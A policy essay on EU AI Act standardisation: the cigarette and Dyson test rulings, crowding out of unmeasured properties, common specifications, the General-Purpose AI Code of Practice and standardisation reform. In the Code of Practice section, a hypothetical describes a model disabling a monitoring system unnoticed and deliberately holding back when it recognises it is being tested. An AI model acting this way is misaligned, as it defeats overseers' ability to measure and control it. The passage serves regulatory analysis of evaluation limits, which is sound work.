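On appeal, a higher Dutch court referred further questions to the Court of Justice, which answered on 21 April 2026 in case C-155/24. *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) explains that the foundation in fact had access to the standards and so could not rely on a different method. The Court also held that access to such standards must be free and that the EU must bear the cost.

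The Dutch appeal court annulled the Rotterdam judgment in October 2026. Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports that the ruling is final and that the NVWA does not have to take enforcement action against the sale of filter cigarettes. The foundation can now only hope for new legislation. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), published on the foundation's website, calls for a different method in the next revision of the directive. The Commission already has the power to adapt the methods to scientific developments.

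The tobacco case differs from Dyson's mainly in who chose the test. The Commission chose testing with an empty receptacle, and the courts could check that choice against the directive that empowered it. The European Parliament and the Council wrote the ISO methods into the tobacco directive themselves, so the courts could strike those methods down only for breaching a higher rule, such as the EU treaties or the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

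### How far these cases apply to AI standards

EN 301 549 comes closest to the conclusion of the four-step argument, because plain language was left out of its mandatory criteria when evaluators had no agreed test for it. Seeman objected to the claim of coverage, and JTC 21 can avoid that problem by recording in Annex Z what its standards do not test.

For construction products, CEN/TC 351 took eight years to produce its first provisional method, even though it was measuring well-defined chemicals. As a rough guide, if JTC 21 took as long from the request of June 2025, its first methods would arrive in 2033. JTC 21 may be faster if it starts with single uses and named disturbances, but slower for properties that still lack a shared definition.

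Critics of an unrealistic AI test could use the Dyson judgments to argue that a test on clean, unchanging data doesn't cover the consistent performance that Article 15 requires, so the Commission should not cite it for that requirement. This argument might not succeed, because the court relied on the wording of a particular directive and reviewed a mandatory method, whereas harmonised standards are voluntary.

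A poor test in a harmonised standard would also be less binding than the cigarette test. The NVWA could not use the more realistic method against a manufacturer that passed the prescribed one. Under the AI Act, the presumption of conformity is rebuttable, so an authority could use evidence from a better test. The authority would need the expertise and data to run that test, and would have to convince a court that its results were more meaningful than those from the test in the cited standard.

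Free access to standards would help outsiders find such weaknesses. For example, a patient group could check whether the images a standard prescribes for testing diagnostic software resemble those from the scanners in its members' hospitals. CEN and CENELEC (2026) read the April judgment as clarifying access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law.

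## Whether measurable properties crowd out important ones

Cigarette makers used ventilation holes that lowered the machine's readings far more than the smoker's intake. Some critics of measurement fear a related problem for AI even where a test is accurate. Providers could work hard on the properties that a standard tests and neglect the rest. The argument runs as follows:

1. A standard has precise clauses on properties that people can measure, and vague clauses or none on the others.
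2. Precise clauses attract engineers' time, auditors' attention and money.
3. A provider has a limited amount of these to spend.
4. Therefore the unmeasured properties get less than they would if there were no standard.

A standard crowds out human oversight only if providers neglect oversight more under it than they would have without the standard.

Measurable properties could crowd out important ones if a committee specifies only what is easy to test, if a provider moves its effort towards the tests, or if authorities look less closely at products that conform.

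### What committees choose to specify

Committees have a motive to stay with what they can measure, because the easiest way around contested value questions is to write precise clauses where nobody objects. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of the standards bodies in the AI Act, describes a dilemma that some commentators see in such questions. CEN and CENELEC arguably lack the legitimacy to settle them themselves, but they may never reach consensus among people with opposed interests, because methods for detecting and correcting bias are far from settled.

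Wanting reproducible results can also lead a committee to choose a worse measure of the same property. Gornet and Maxwell describe two ways of scoring how equally a face recognition system treats different groups. One compares the error rates of the best-served and worst-served groups, but small changes in the test can change the result a lot. The other averages the error rates of all groups, which is more stable but can hide a badly served group. For example, a system with an error rate of 1% for nine groups and 11% for the tenth has an average of 2%, the same as a system with 2% for every group. A committee that wants laboratories to get matching results has a reason to choose the average, even though the concern is usually the worst-served group.

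Fundamental rights are especially hard to reduce to a pass mark. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) contrasts a standard's clear result, compliant or non-compliant, with the proportionality assessment that rights usually require. Assessing proportionality means judging whether the purpose of an interference with a right justifies it in the particular case. The same face recognition error rate might be tolerable in a search for a missing child but not in a search for fare dodgers.

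The drafts for the AI Act partly follow the predicted pattern. According to ETUC's newsletter of February 2026, the draft on datasets defines metrics for qualities such as completeness and correctness. The draft on bias partly leaves companies to decide a more basic question, which is what bias counts as unwanted. CEN's summary of its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". That specification does not exempt a company from discrimination law. An older technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027* (2023), lists several formulas for fairness, including equal selection rates and equal error rates.

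The tables of contents of two other drafts roughly show how much text each subject gets. The drafts are prEN 18228 on risk management, in iTeh Standards' copy, and CEN's prEN 18229-3 on human oversight, which DIN issued in August 2026.

| Draft | Subject | Approximate length | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Criteria for acceptable risk | 4 pages | Main text |
| Risk management | Testing | 3 pages | Main text |
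| Risk management | Fundamental rights | 5 pages | Informative annex |
| Human oversight | Functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, or reaching a safe state | 2 pages | Main text |
| Human oversight | Automation bias and human factors | Less than 1 page | Main text |

Fundamental rights get more pages than testing, but those pages are in an annex that a provider may disregard. The material on human oversight gives more space to functions that an assessor can try out than to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Length is a poor guide to the effort a requirement demands, because one sentence requiring a trial with hospital staff could take a provider more work than ten pages about override buttons.

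The human oversight draft also counts against the pattern, because it has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) had suggested that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for this bias, but expected legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to require such costly testing for all high-risk systems. Given the new clause, that expectation seems too pessimistic, at least in part. How far it was wrong depends on whether the final standard requires a trial with real users or accepts a cheaper method.

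The most measurable subjects did not come first. Portail Qualité lists a finished European standard on the competence of AI ethicists, which covers their knowledge, skills and attitudes. The draft on human oversight came out within days of the start of the German project for a separate standard on accuracy, the property with the best measurement methods. Work on accuracy had begun earlier in a joint draft with robustness, so the order partly reflects the committee's reorganisation. Even so, the order is hard to reconcile with the idea that the committee simply avoids whatever it cannot measure.

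### How a provider divides its effort

Suppose the standard has a good test for one property and a vague clause on another. Economists have a well-known model of what happens next. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. The contractor's pay is

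pay = αx + β

where x is the measured result, β is a fixed sum and α is the size of the bonus for each unit of x.

The contractor finds an hour spent on detail as tiring as an hour spent on speed. If α is above zero, only speed earns a bonus, so the contractor spends every hour on it. If α is zero, neither task earns a bonus, and the contractor is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, so the homeowner still gets some of both for the fixed payment.

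They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentive should be for other tasks that compete for the same time.

For an AI provider, the measured task might be finding ill patients in a set of test images, and the unmeasured one might be making sure that doctors notice when the system is wrong. Assume that the provider has 10 units of effort, and that

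safety = √(measured effort × unmeasured effort)

The multiplication makes both kinds of effort necessary, since safety is zero if either is missing.

| Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 1 | 5 |

Moving four units to the measured task reduces safety from 5 to 3, and moving the last unit reduces it to 0. The fourth row shows that a provider with only one unit on the unmeasured task needs a total budget of 26 units to reach the safety that an even split of 10 would give.

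Unlike the contractor's bonus, a harmonised standard is normally pass or fail, and a provider gains no further presumption of conformity by exceeding the limit. If passing takes 4 of the provider's 10 units, it can spend the other 6 on the unmeasured task, which gives a safety of 4.9. If passing takes 9 units, only one is left. Crowding out is therefore a greater danger when passing takes a large share of the provider's budget, or when customers keep rewarding higher scores above the pass mark.

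### When effort is not diverted

The model's result depends on the two tasks competing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the case in which work on one task makes the other easier, and there a stronger incentive for the measured task becomes more desirable. For example, a provider that collects X-rays from twenty hospitals for an accuracy test may find that doctors at one of them misread the software's warnings. Suppose every unit of measured effort also produces half a unit of unmeasured effort. Putting all 10 units into the measured task then gives √(10 × 5), or about 7.1, while an even split gives √(5 × 7.5), or about 6.1. In this example, the test encourages the provider to put all its effort into the measured task, which is the best possible split.

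Liability can also lead a provider to put some effort into properties that are not measured. Suppose a provider has 10 units of effort, and each unit it puts into measured properties brings in €30,000 of sales. If only sales matter, it puts all 10 units there and earns €300,000. Now suppose that each point of safety also saves it €40,000 in expected damages. Its best split is then 8 units on measured properties and 2 on unmeasured ones. This gives 4 points of safety and is worth €400,000, of which €240,000 is sales and €160,000 is avoided damages. An even split would be worth only €350,000.

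Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion about who owns a business asset. A fast-food franchisee bears the restaurant's long-term gains and losses, so the chain can let the franchisee keep at least 90% of sales without much fear that the restaurant will fall into disrepair. The salaried manager of a similar chain-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This pattern fits their model but does not rule out other explanations.

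Liability works this way only if people notice the harm and trace it to the provider. A hospital may discover that software missed a tumour, but a rejected job applicant will rarely learn how the ranking software treated other people, so the maker of that software has less reason to fear liability.

Another remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. A provider could similarly have one team prepare the software for its tests and another study how doctors use it. The second team could then focus on its study, though the provider might still cut its budget.

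Whether a standard crowds out unmeasured work also depends on what the provider would have done without it. A provider that would have spent one unit on each task has a safety of 1. If the standard leads it to spend 9 units on the measured task and 1 on the unmeasured task, safety rises to 3 and the unmeasured task loses nothing, so the fourth step of the argument fails. Strictly speaking, crowding out occurs only if a provider was already doing serious work on the unmeasured property and gives some of it up.

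### What is known about AI providers

AI developers work towards measured scores. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. That ranking belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model Meta released. Gornet and Maxwell describe companies competing on face recognition tests run by NIST, the US standards institute, where a company can choose which type of error to work on. Reducing false matches protects people from wrongful accusations, while reducing missed matches keeps the system from repeatedly rejecting legitimate users. A company that reports only its score on the bias benchmark BBQ gets little public credit for work on other forms of bias.

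These cases support the argument's second step, that measurement attracts effort, but not its conclusion. Nobody has shown that Meta would have done more safety work without Chatbot Arena, or that makers of face recognition neglected something else because of NIST's tests. A good study would compare what providers spent on an unmeasured property before and after a test for a related property became important. No such study of AI providers seems to exist.

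Researchers also cannot yet observe the effect under the AI Act, because the only cited standard contains no fixed test of an AI system. Machine-learning research mostly evaluates models by comparing them with one another, whereas the Act requires a system to be good enough for a particular use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see a risk that companies will default to comparing models, which they consider more superficial, to show compliance. This is a forecast, though a plausible one, since companies already have the tools to make such comparisons.

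Studies of certification offer a little evidence that work on one property does not divert effort from others. Companies that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 did not have more injuries afterwards, which might have happened if work on quality had taken effort away from workplace safety.

### Whether authorities look less closely

A presumption of conformity could weaken the outside check on providers. Gornet and Maxwell think hardly any manufacturer would depart from a harmonised standard, because the commercial risk is so large. They also argue that a metric gains legitimacy when it enters a standard. A company could then present the one measure by which its system looks fair and leave out those by which it discriminates. Buyers may also be less suspicious, because many people mistake the CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that its product complies with EU law, for a guarantee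 of quality.

In law, an inspector has no reason to presume that a product meets requirements that Annex Z does not cover. Measurable properties could crowd out important ones if inspectors treat a conforming product as generally safe, or if the annex lists requirements that the standard does not fully cover.

If an authority can inspect 20 of the 200 hiring systems on its market and chooses them at random, each system has a 10% chance of inspection. If it chooses only from the 100 systems that do not follow a standard, their chance rises to 20% and the chance for the other 100 falls to zero. If serious faults are equally common in both groups, the authority should find about as many as before. But providers that follow the standard no longer have to worry that an inspector will examine what it leaves out.

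The reverse could also happen, because an authority that can presume accuracy does not have to repeat accuracy tests and could spend the time watching how recruiters use the software. Which happens depends on how authorities set their priorities. There are arguments for this mechanism but no evidence. Gornet and Maxwell mention breast implants and glucose monitors that carried the CE mark and turned out to be seriously defective, but these cases do not show that a standard had made authorities less vigilant.

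### The opposite danger

Many critics of the AI standards complain instead that they measure too little because they leave so much to the provider. Tamponi and colleagues worry that general standards on robustness leave providers too much to interpret, which could lead to arbitrary choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues likewise say that existing international standards on software testing and machine learning evaluation offer more guidance on procedure than on acceptable performance.

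If the final texts look like this, they will contain few precise clauses on the product that could attract effort, so the crowding-out argument fails at its first step. A patient would then have more reason to fear that nobody had measured accuracy properly than that work on accuracy had taken time away from something else.

Too many process requirements can also crowd out important properties. An auditor can easily check whether a file is complete, so paperwork gets measured instead of the quality of the system. A provider that puts nine units of effort into its files and one into its software has the same problem as one that puts nine into a benchmark. CEN's draft of EN 18286 leaves room for this on a small scale. It defines a quality objective as a "measurable goal", and a maker of hiring software could meet that definition more easily with "answer complaints within ten days" than with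 a fairness goal. Replacing outcome requirements with process requirements therefore changes what gets crowded out but does not necessarily prevent crowding out.

Supporters of broad standards also argue that including a property nobody can measure yet creates demand for a way to measure it. If the human oversight standard requires every provider to test for automation bias, laboratories will have good reason to develop a test they can sell. Something similar happened with construction products, where test methods for dangerous substances followed the Commission's request, though the first took eight years.

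Work on AI methods is also advancing. ETUC's newsletter reported that a new part of the ISO/IEC series on neural networks, covering statistical methods for assessing robustness, had reached its final ballot. It is unclear how much of this progress is due to the Act. In 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing the benchmarks that Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage. Naming a property seems to help methods develop more when somebody has a deadline, a budget or a paying customer.

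An imperfect test may be much better than none. Suppose 30 of 100 triage systems are dangerous, and a test detects 60% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. It lets through 12 dangerous systems and 63 good ones, so the share of dangerous systems on the market falls from 30% to 16%. The test also keeps seven good systems off the market, a loss many hospitals would accept. Even a score without a pass mark can be useful. Gornet and Maxwell oppose thresholds for fairness, but they still want standards to define fairness measures so that buyers can compare products and companies have to compete.

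The benefit shrinks if providers learn to pass the test without making their systems safer. If the test then detects only 20% of the dangerous systems, 24 of them pass along with the 63 good ones, and the dangerous systems' share of the market rises back to about 28%. Hospitals that stopped doing their own checks because they trusted the test could then be worse off than before. Laboratories can slow the test's decline by drawing fresh patient records for each assessment, if the standard specifies how to draw them so that results remain comparable.

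## Other legal routes for properties that no standard can yet test

If a standard does not test a property, the provider must still meet the legal requirement and show compliance another way. EU law offers several ways to do this, and authorities give them very different weight.

### Gaps that a standard declares

Suppose JTC 21 publishes a robustness standard that tests X-ray software for blur, brightness and noise, and Annex Z states that the standard does not cover images from unfamiliar scanners. A provider whose software passes has a presumption of conformity for the three disturbances. For unfamiliar scanners, the provider must demonstrate conformity itself, perhaps with a trial on ten scanner models, an outside expert's review and a plan to monitor results in hospitals.

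Committees publish technical specifications and technical reports, which have no legal effect but can strengthen such a case. A technical specification often contains a test that is not yet mature enough for a full standard. Following the specification gives no presumption of conformity, but a test that outside specialists have agreed on is more persuasive than one the company invented.

A declared gap can also change who checks the product. Under Article 43(3), which the European Parliament and Council reworded in July 2026, some manufacturers can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they keep this option only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. For example, if a high-risk toy robot uses AI to stop its arm before it pinches a child, and the standards cover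 every requirement except robustness, the maker needs an outside body to assess the toy. An independent check makes sense where no standard test exists, but the rule also gives manufacturers a reason to press the committee to claim full coverage.

Under the same paragraph, manufacturers do not have to choose an outside assessment just because a product contains high-risk AI. The two rules are compatible if the condition about standards still applies, but companies may argue that it does not.

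Where a standard is missing, another law can sometimes take its place. Under a new paragraph in Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets certain Cyber Resilience Act conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. For machinery, the legislators told the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Until that law has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those cited under the AI Act. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that parts of the Act need not apply. These changes reduce duplication, but the committees writing standards for the other laws will face the same shortage of tests.

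### Formal objections

If Annex Z overstates what a standard covers, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object under Article 11 of the 2012 standardisation regulation. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults a committee or other experts and then decides. If the standard has not yet been cited, the Commission can cite it, cite it with a restriction or refuse to cite it. If the standard is already cited, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. It can also ask the standards body to revise the text.

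Companies and consumer groups cannot make a formal objection. A patient group that thought the X-ray standard overstated its coverage would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to make one.

An objector can challenge a standard without an agreed test of the whole property. For example, it could show that a system passes every test in the standard but misses half the ill patients on images from an older scanner. The Commission could then restrict the citation, as it did for passwords in EN 18031.

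A successful objection removes a presumption of conformity but does not supply the missing test. After Belgium and Denmark objected to the packaging standards, the Commission refused in 2001 to cite three of them, and manufacturers had to wait until 2005 for cited versions. Objections can also fail, as Germany's did over emissions from wood flooring.

### Common specifications

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write technical rules itself and adopt them after a vote by representatives of the member states. A system that follows these common specifications has the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

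- No European standards body accepted the request.
- The standards bodies missed the deadline.
- The standards insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

A further condition is that the Commission has not cited a standard covering the requirements and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

The ground on fundamental rights lets the Commission act even if a standard is technically sound. Suppose the bias standard lets the maker of hiring software choose between comparing selection rates and comparing error rates. The Commission could decide that this choice protects applicants too little and require both. However, if it had already cited the standard for that requirement, it would probably have to withdraw or restrict the citation first. The ground is therefore most useful while a standard is awaiting citation.

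Lateness is easier to establish because most of the drafts are overdue. But the standards on risk management and cybersecurity are due for publication in early 2027, so the Commission could hardly argue that it expects no citation within a reasonable period. Robustness is a better candidate because it has no title on Luxembourg's list of major projects.

The Commission can set thresholds with more authority than a committee such as JTC 21, but neither can make laboratories agree on how to measure human oversight. For example, the Commission's 2022 common specifications for certain diagnostic devices require HIV screening tests to have a specificity of at least 99.5% among blood donors, so a test may wrongly flag no more than 25 of 5,000 healthy donors. Laboratories already knew how to measure specificity, so the specifications only had to set an acceptable rate of false positives. The same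 approach would suit the accuracy of triage software, but not the effectiveness of human oversight.

Common specifications also put more pressure on providers than standards do. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, which is hard without an agreed way to measure the property.

The European Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications for AI yet. Before it does, it must consult the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups. The Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the forum adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November 2026 and that members discussed AI companions and AI agents. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are permanent members of the forum, so they can comment on specifications meant to replace their own standards.

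### Guidelines, sandboxes and benchmarks

The Commission can issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Guidelines do not bind the courts and give no presumption of conformity, but national authorities are likely to follow them. The July 2026 regulation requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 for makers of products covered by older safety law. It also requires guidance on post-market monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

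That template replaces a binding one that the Commission was due to adopt. The change gives providers more freedom but less certainty. For example, a company that checks 50 of its triage decisions a month may not know whether an authority will consider that enough.

For human oversight, a regulatory sandbox may be more useful. In a sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it, sometimes in real conditions. A provider of triage software could plant errors in one hospital's work for three months and record how many the doctors catch, with doctors ready to correct any that are missed. The authority's report at the end gives no presumption of conformity, but other authorities and assessment bodies must take it positively into account. Every member state must have at least one sandbox, alone or with others, by 2 August 2027. The duties for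 Annex III systems apply four months later, so few providers will have results in time.

A result from one hospital is not an agreed measurement method. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of such methods but sets no deadline, and a benchmark has no legal effect until it becomes part of a standard or common specification.

The duty has produced little so far. Some facilities that could run the interlaboratory studies needed for a robustness test already exist. LNE, the French national metrology institute, evaluates AI systems, and since 2023 the EU has co-funded test facilities for AI in manufacturing, health care, farming and cities. None of them seems to have produced an agreed method for robustness in general or for human oversight.

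### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Commission itself enforces separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The 2025 standardisation request does not cover these rules. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but no harmonised standard supplies such protocols.

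Until a harmonised standard is published, providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The European Parliament and Council describe such codes as having limited legal effect and confirm that following one gives no presumption of conformity. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

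The Code's chapter on safety and security names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter does not prescribe a test for this. In outline, it requires the provider to:

- define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached
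- carry out evaluations that are at least state of the art
- minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately performing badly
- allow a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards
- have qualified outsiders evaluate the model too, with some exceptions

Suppose a provider sets a tier at the point where a model can switch off a monitoring system unnoticed in 20% of trials, and treats 10% as the limit to leave a margin. Its model succeeds in 8% of trials, so the provider goes ahead. If the model recognised half the trials as tests and held back completely in those, it succeeded in 16% of the others, which is above the provider's limit. The Commission can verify that the provider set a tier, ran the trials and kept a margin, but it has no agreed method for checking whether the 8% reflects what the model can do.

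The provider chooses the threshold, as in the draft standard on AI risk management, but the Code is stricter about the choice of tests. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, whereas the standardisation request does not oblige JTC 21 to include experimental research. If researchers find a better way to detect test awareness, signatories may have to use it without waiting for an amendment to the Code. This makes a code better suited than a standard to immature tests, although providers cannot know exactly which tests they will need.

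Other duties in the Code concern the company's organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An outsider can check an organisation chart or a budget fairly easily, but risk culture is at least as hard to measure as robustness. The study concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification, and turns them into a detailed checklist.

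Harmonised standards could eventually replace the Code, because Article 40(2) also provides for standardisation requests on general-purpose models. The Commission does not appear to have issued one, and no drafting seems to have begun. Until it requests a standard, the Commission cannot adopt common specifications under Article 41 either. It can, however, adopt common rules under Article 56 if it finds the Code inadequate.

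### A new request for product manufacturers

The July 2026 regulation added another request to Article 40(2). The Commission must, "without undue delay", ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and older product safety law together. A maker of diagnostic software, for example, might then use one clinical study as evidence under both the AI Act and medical device law. The request covers the rules for high-risk systems, so it leaves out general-purpose models.

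According to the regulation's recitals, the new documents should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited. For the AI Act, that means only EN 18286, so joint work can begin with quality management but has little to build on for accuracy or robustness. Later work under the request could set the sector thresholds that Bisconti and Galisai propose. However, the request's stated aims are legal certainty, lower costs and less duplicate testing, and the recitals do not mention missing tests.

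### The proposed reform of standardisation

The Commission announced a proposal to replace the 2012 standardisation regulation on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). One reason for the reform, Adach explains, is that the existing system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) sets out the main changes:

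- clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests
- common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure"
- wider use of outside technical specifications, under defined conditions
- interim documents that can support conformity while a full standard is in preparation
- technical work by other standards organisations where the need is urgent or highly specialised

The Commission estimates that these measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The first request for AI standards was made in 2023, so a six-year process would end in 2029 and a four-year process in 2027, the year the duties for Annex III systems begin to apply. But the reform will probably come too late for the current AI drafts, because the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it.

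The change on interim documents matters most for properties that are hard to test. For example, CEN published a provisional method for indoor emissions from building products four years before the full standard. Under the proposed rules, manufacturers might have used that method to support claims of conformity until the full standard came out. AI providers could use a provisional robustness test in the same way.

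A weak test could acquire legal weight before laboratories have found its faults. How serious this risk is depends on what "support conformity" comes to mean. If an interim document only counts as evidence, an authority can disregard a bad test, but if it gives a presumption of conformity, the authority has to show that the product does not comply.

The Commission could also send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article by the Greek open technologies organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. This could bring in groups that already develop AI tests. All the organisations would have to publish a list of who takes part in developing each standard. If the lists give affiliations, they would meet one of Corporate Europe Observatory's demands about JTC 21.

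### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Legal certainty for the provider | Expertise | Democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard with declared gaps | Slow | High for covered parts, low for the rest | Broad technical expertise | Indirect, through Commission review and formal objections |
| Common specifications | Unknown for AI | High for covered parts | Depends on whom the Commission consults | Member states vote |
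| Commission guidelines | Potentially fast | Low | Depends on whom the Commission consults | Limited |
| Code of Practice | About ten months to draft | Medium | Independent experts, with outside comments | Limited; the Commission assesses the Code |

The Code's drafters worked much faster than JTC 21, which had only one cited standard three years after the first request. But their task was easier, because the Code leaves many tests and thresholds to providers and did not have to satisfy the rules for harmonised standards.

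Common specifications are the most disputed route. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that harmonised standards should remain the main way to show compliance and that common specifications should be confined to well-defined exceptional cases. It wants clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy in the drafting. It also points to unresolved copyright questions, which could arise if the Commission wanted to reuse a test from an existing standard. KAN, a German body for occupational safety in standardisation, published its own critical assessment of common specifications in 2024, according to its *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

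Critics also fear that common specifications will become a parallel system. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ warns of fragmentation because the reform and Omnibus IV, a separate package of changes to product laws, would create different procedures. According to a summary on the European Parliament's website, Omnibus IV would let the Commission adopt common specifications for electrical and electronic equipment as a last resort. The Parliament could submit a detailed explanation if it thought they fell short of the essential requirements. Article 41 of the AI Act gives this right only to member states, so adding the Parliament would strengthen democratic control with little delay.

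The call to keep common specifications exceptional is reasonable where a committee is likely to deliver a test soon. It is weaker where only a threshold is missing, because waiting will not give a committee the authority to set one.

Industry has also resisted adding European standards organisations. Before the proposal appeared, Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, argued that having more of them would dilute industry's ability to contribute. This concern is fair, since a company with only a few experts cannot follow many organisations, but a narrow request to one specialised laboratory network would add much less work than a fourth general standards body.

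The problem affects small companies most. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other small-business groups, welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation. One of these groups, SMEunited, had already objected in a press release, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal risks reducing small companies' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation.

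Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, wants the committees to have a more balanced membership. Inclusiveness was also a theme of a March hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, according to its *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026). A more balanced committee would have a better claim to decide how large a difference in error rates between groups is tolerable. But it would still need the same experiments as any other committee to find out whether a tired doctor notices the system's mistakes.
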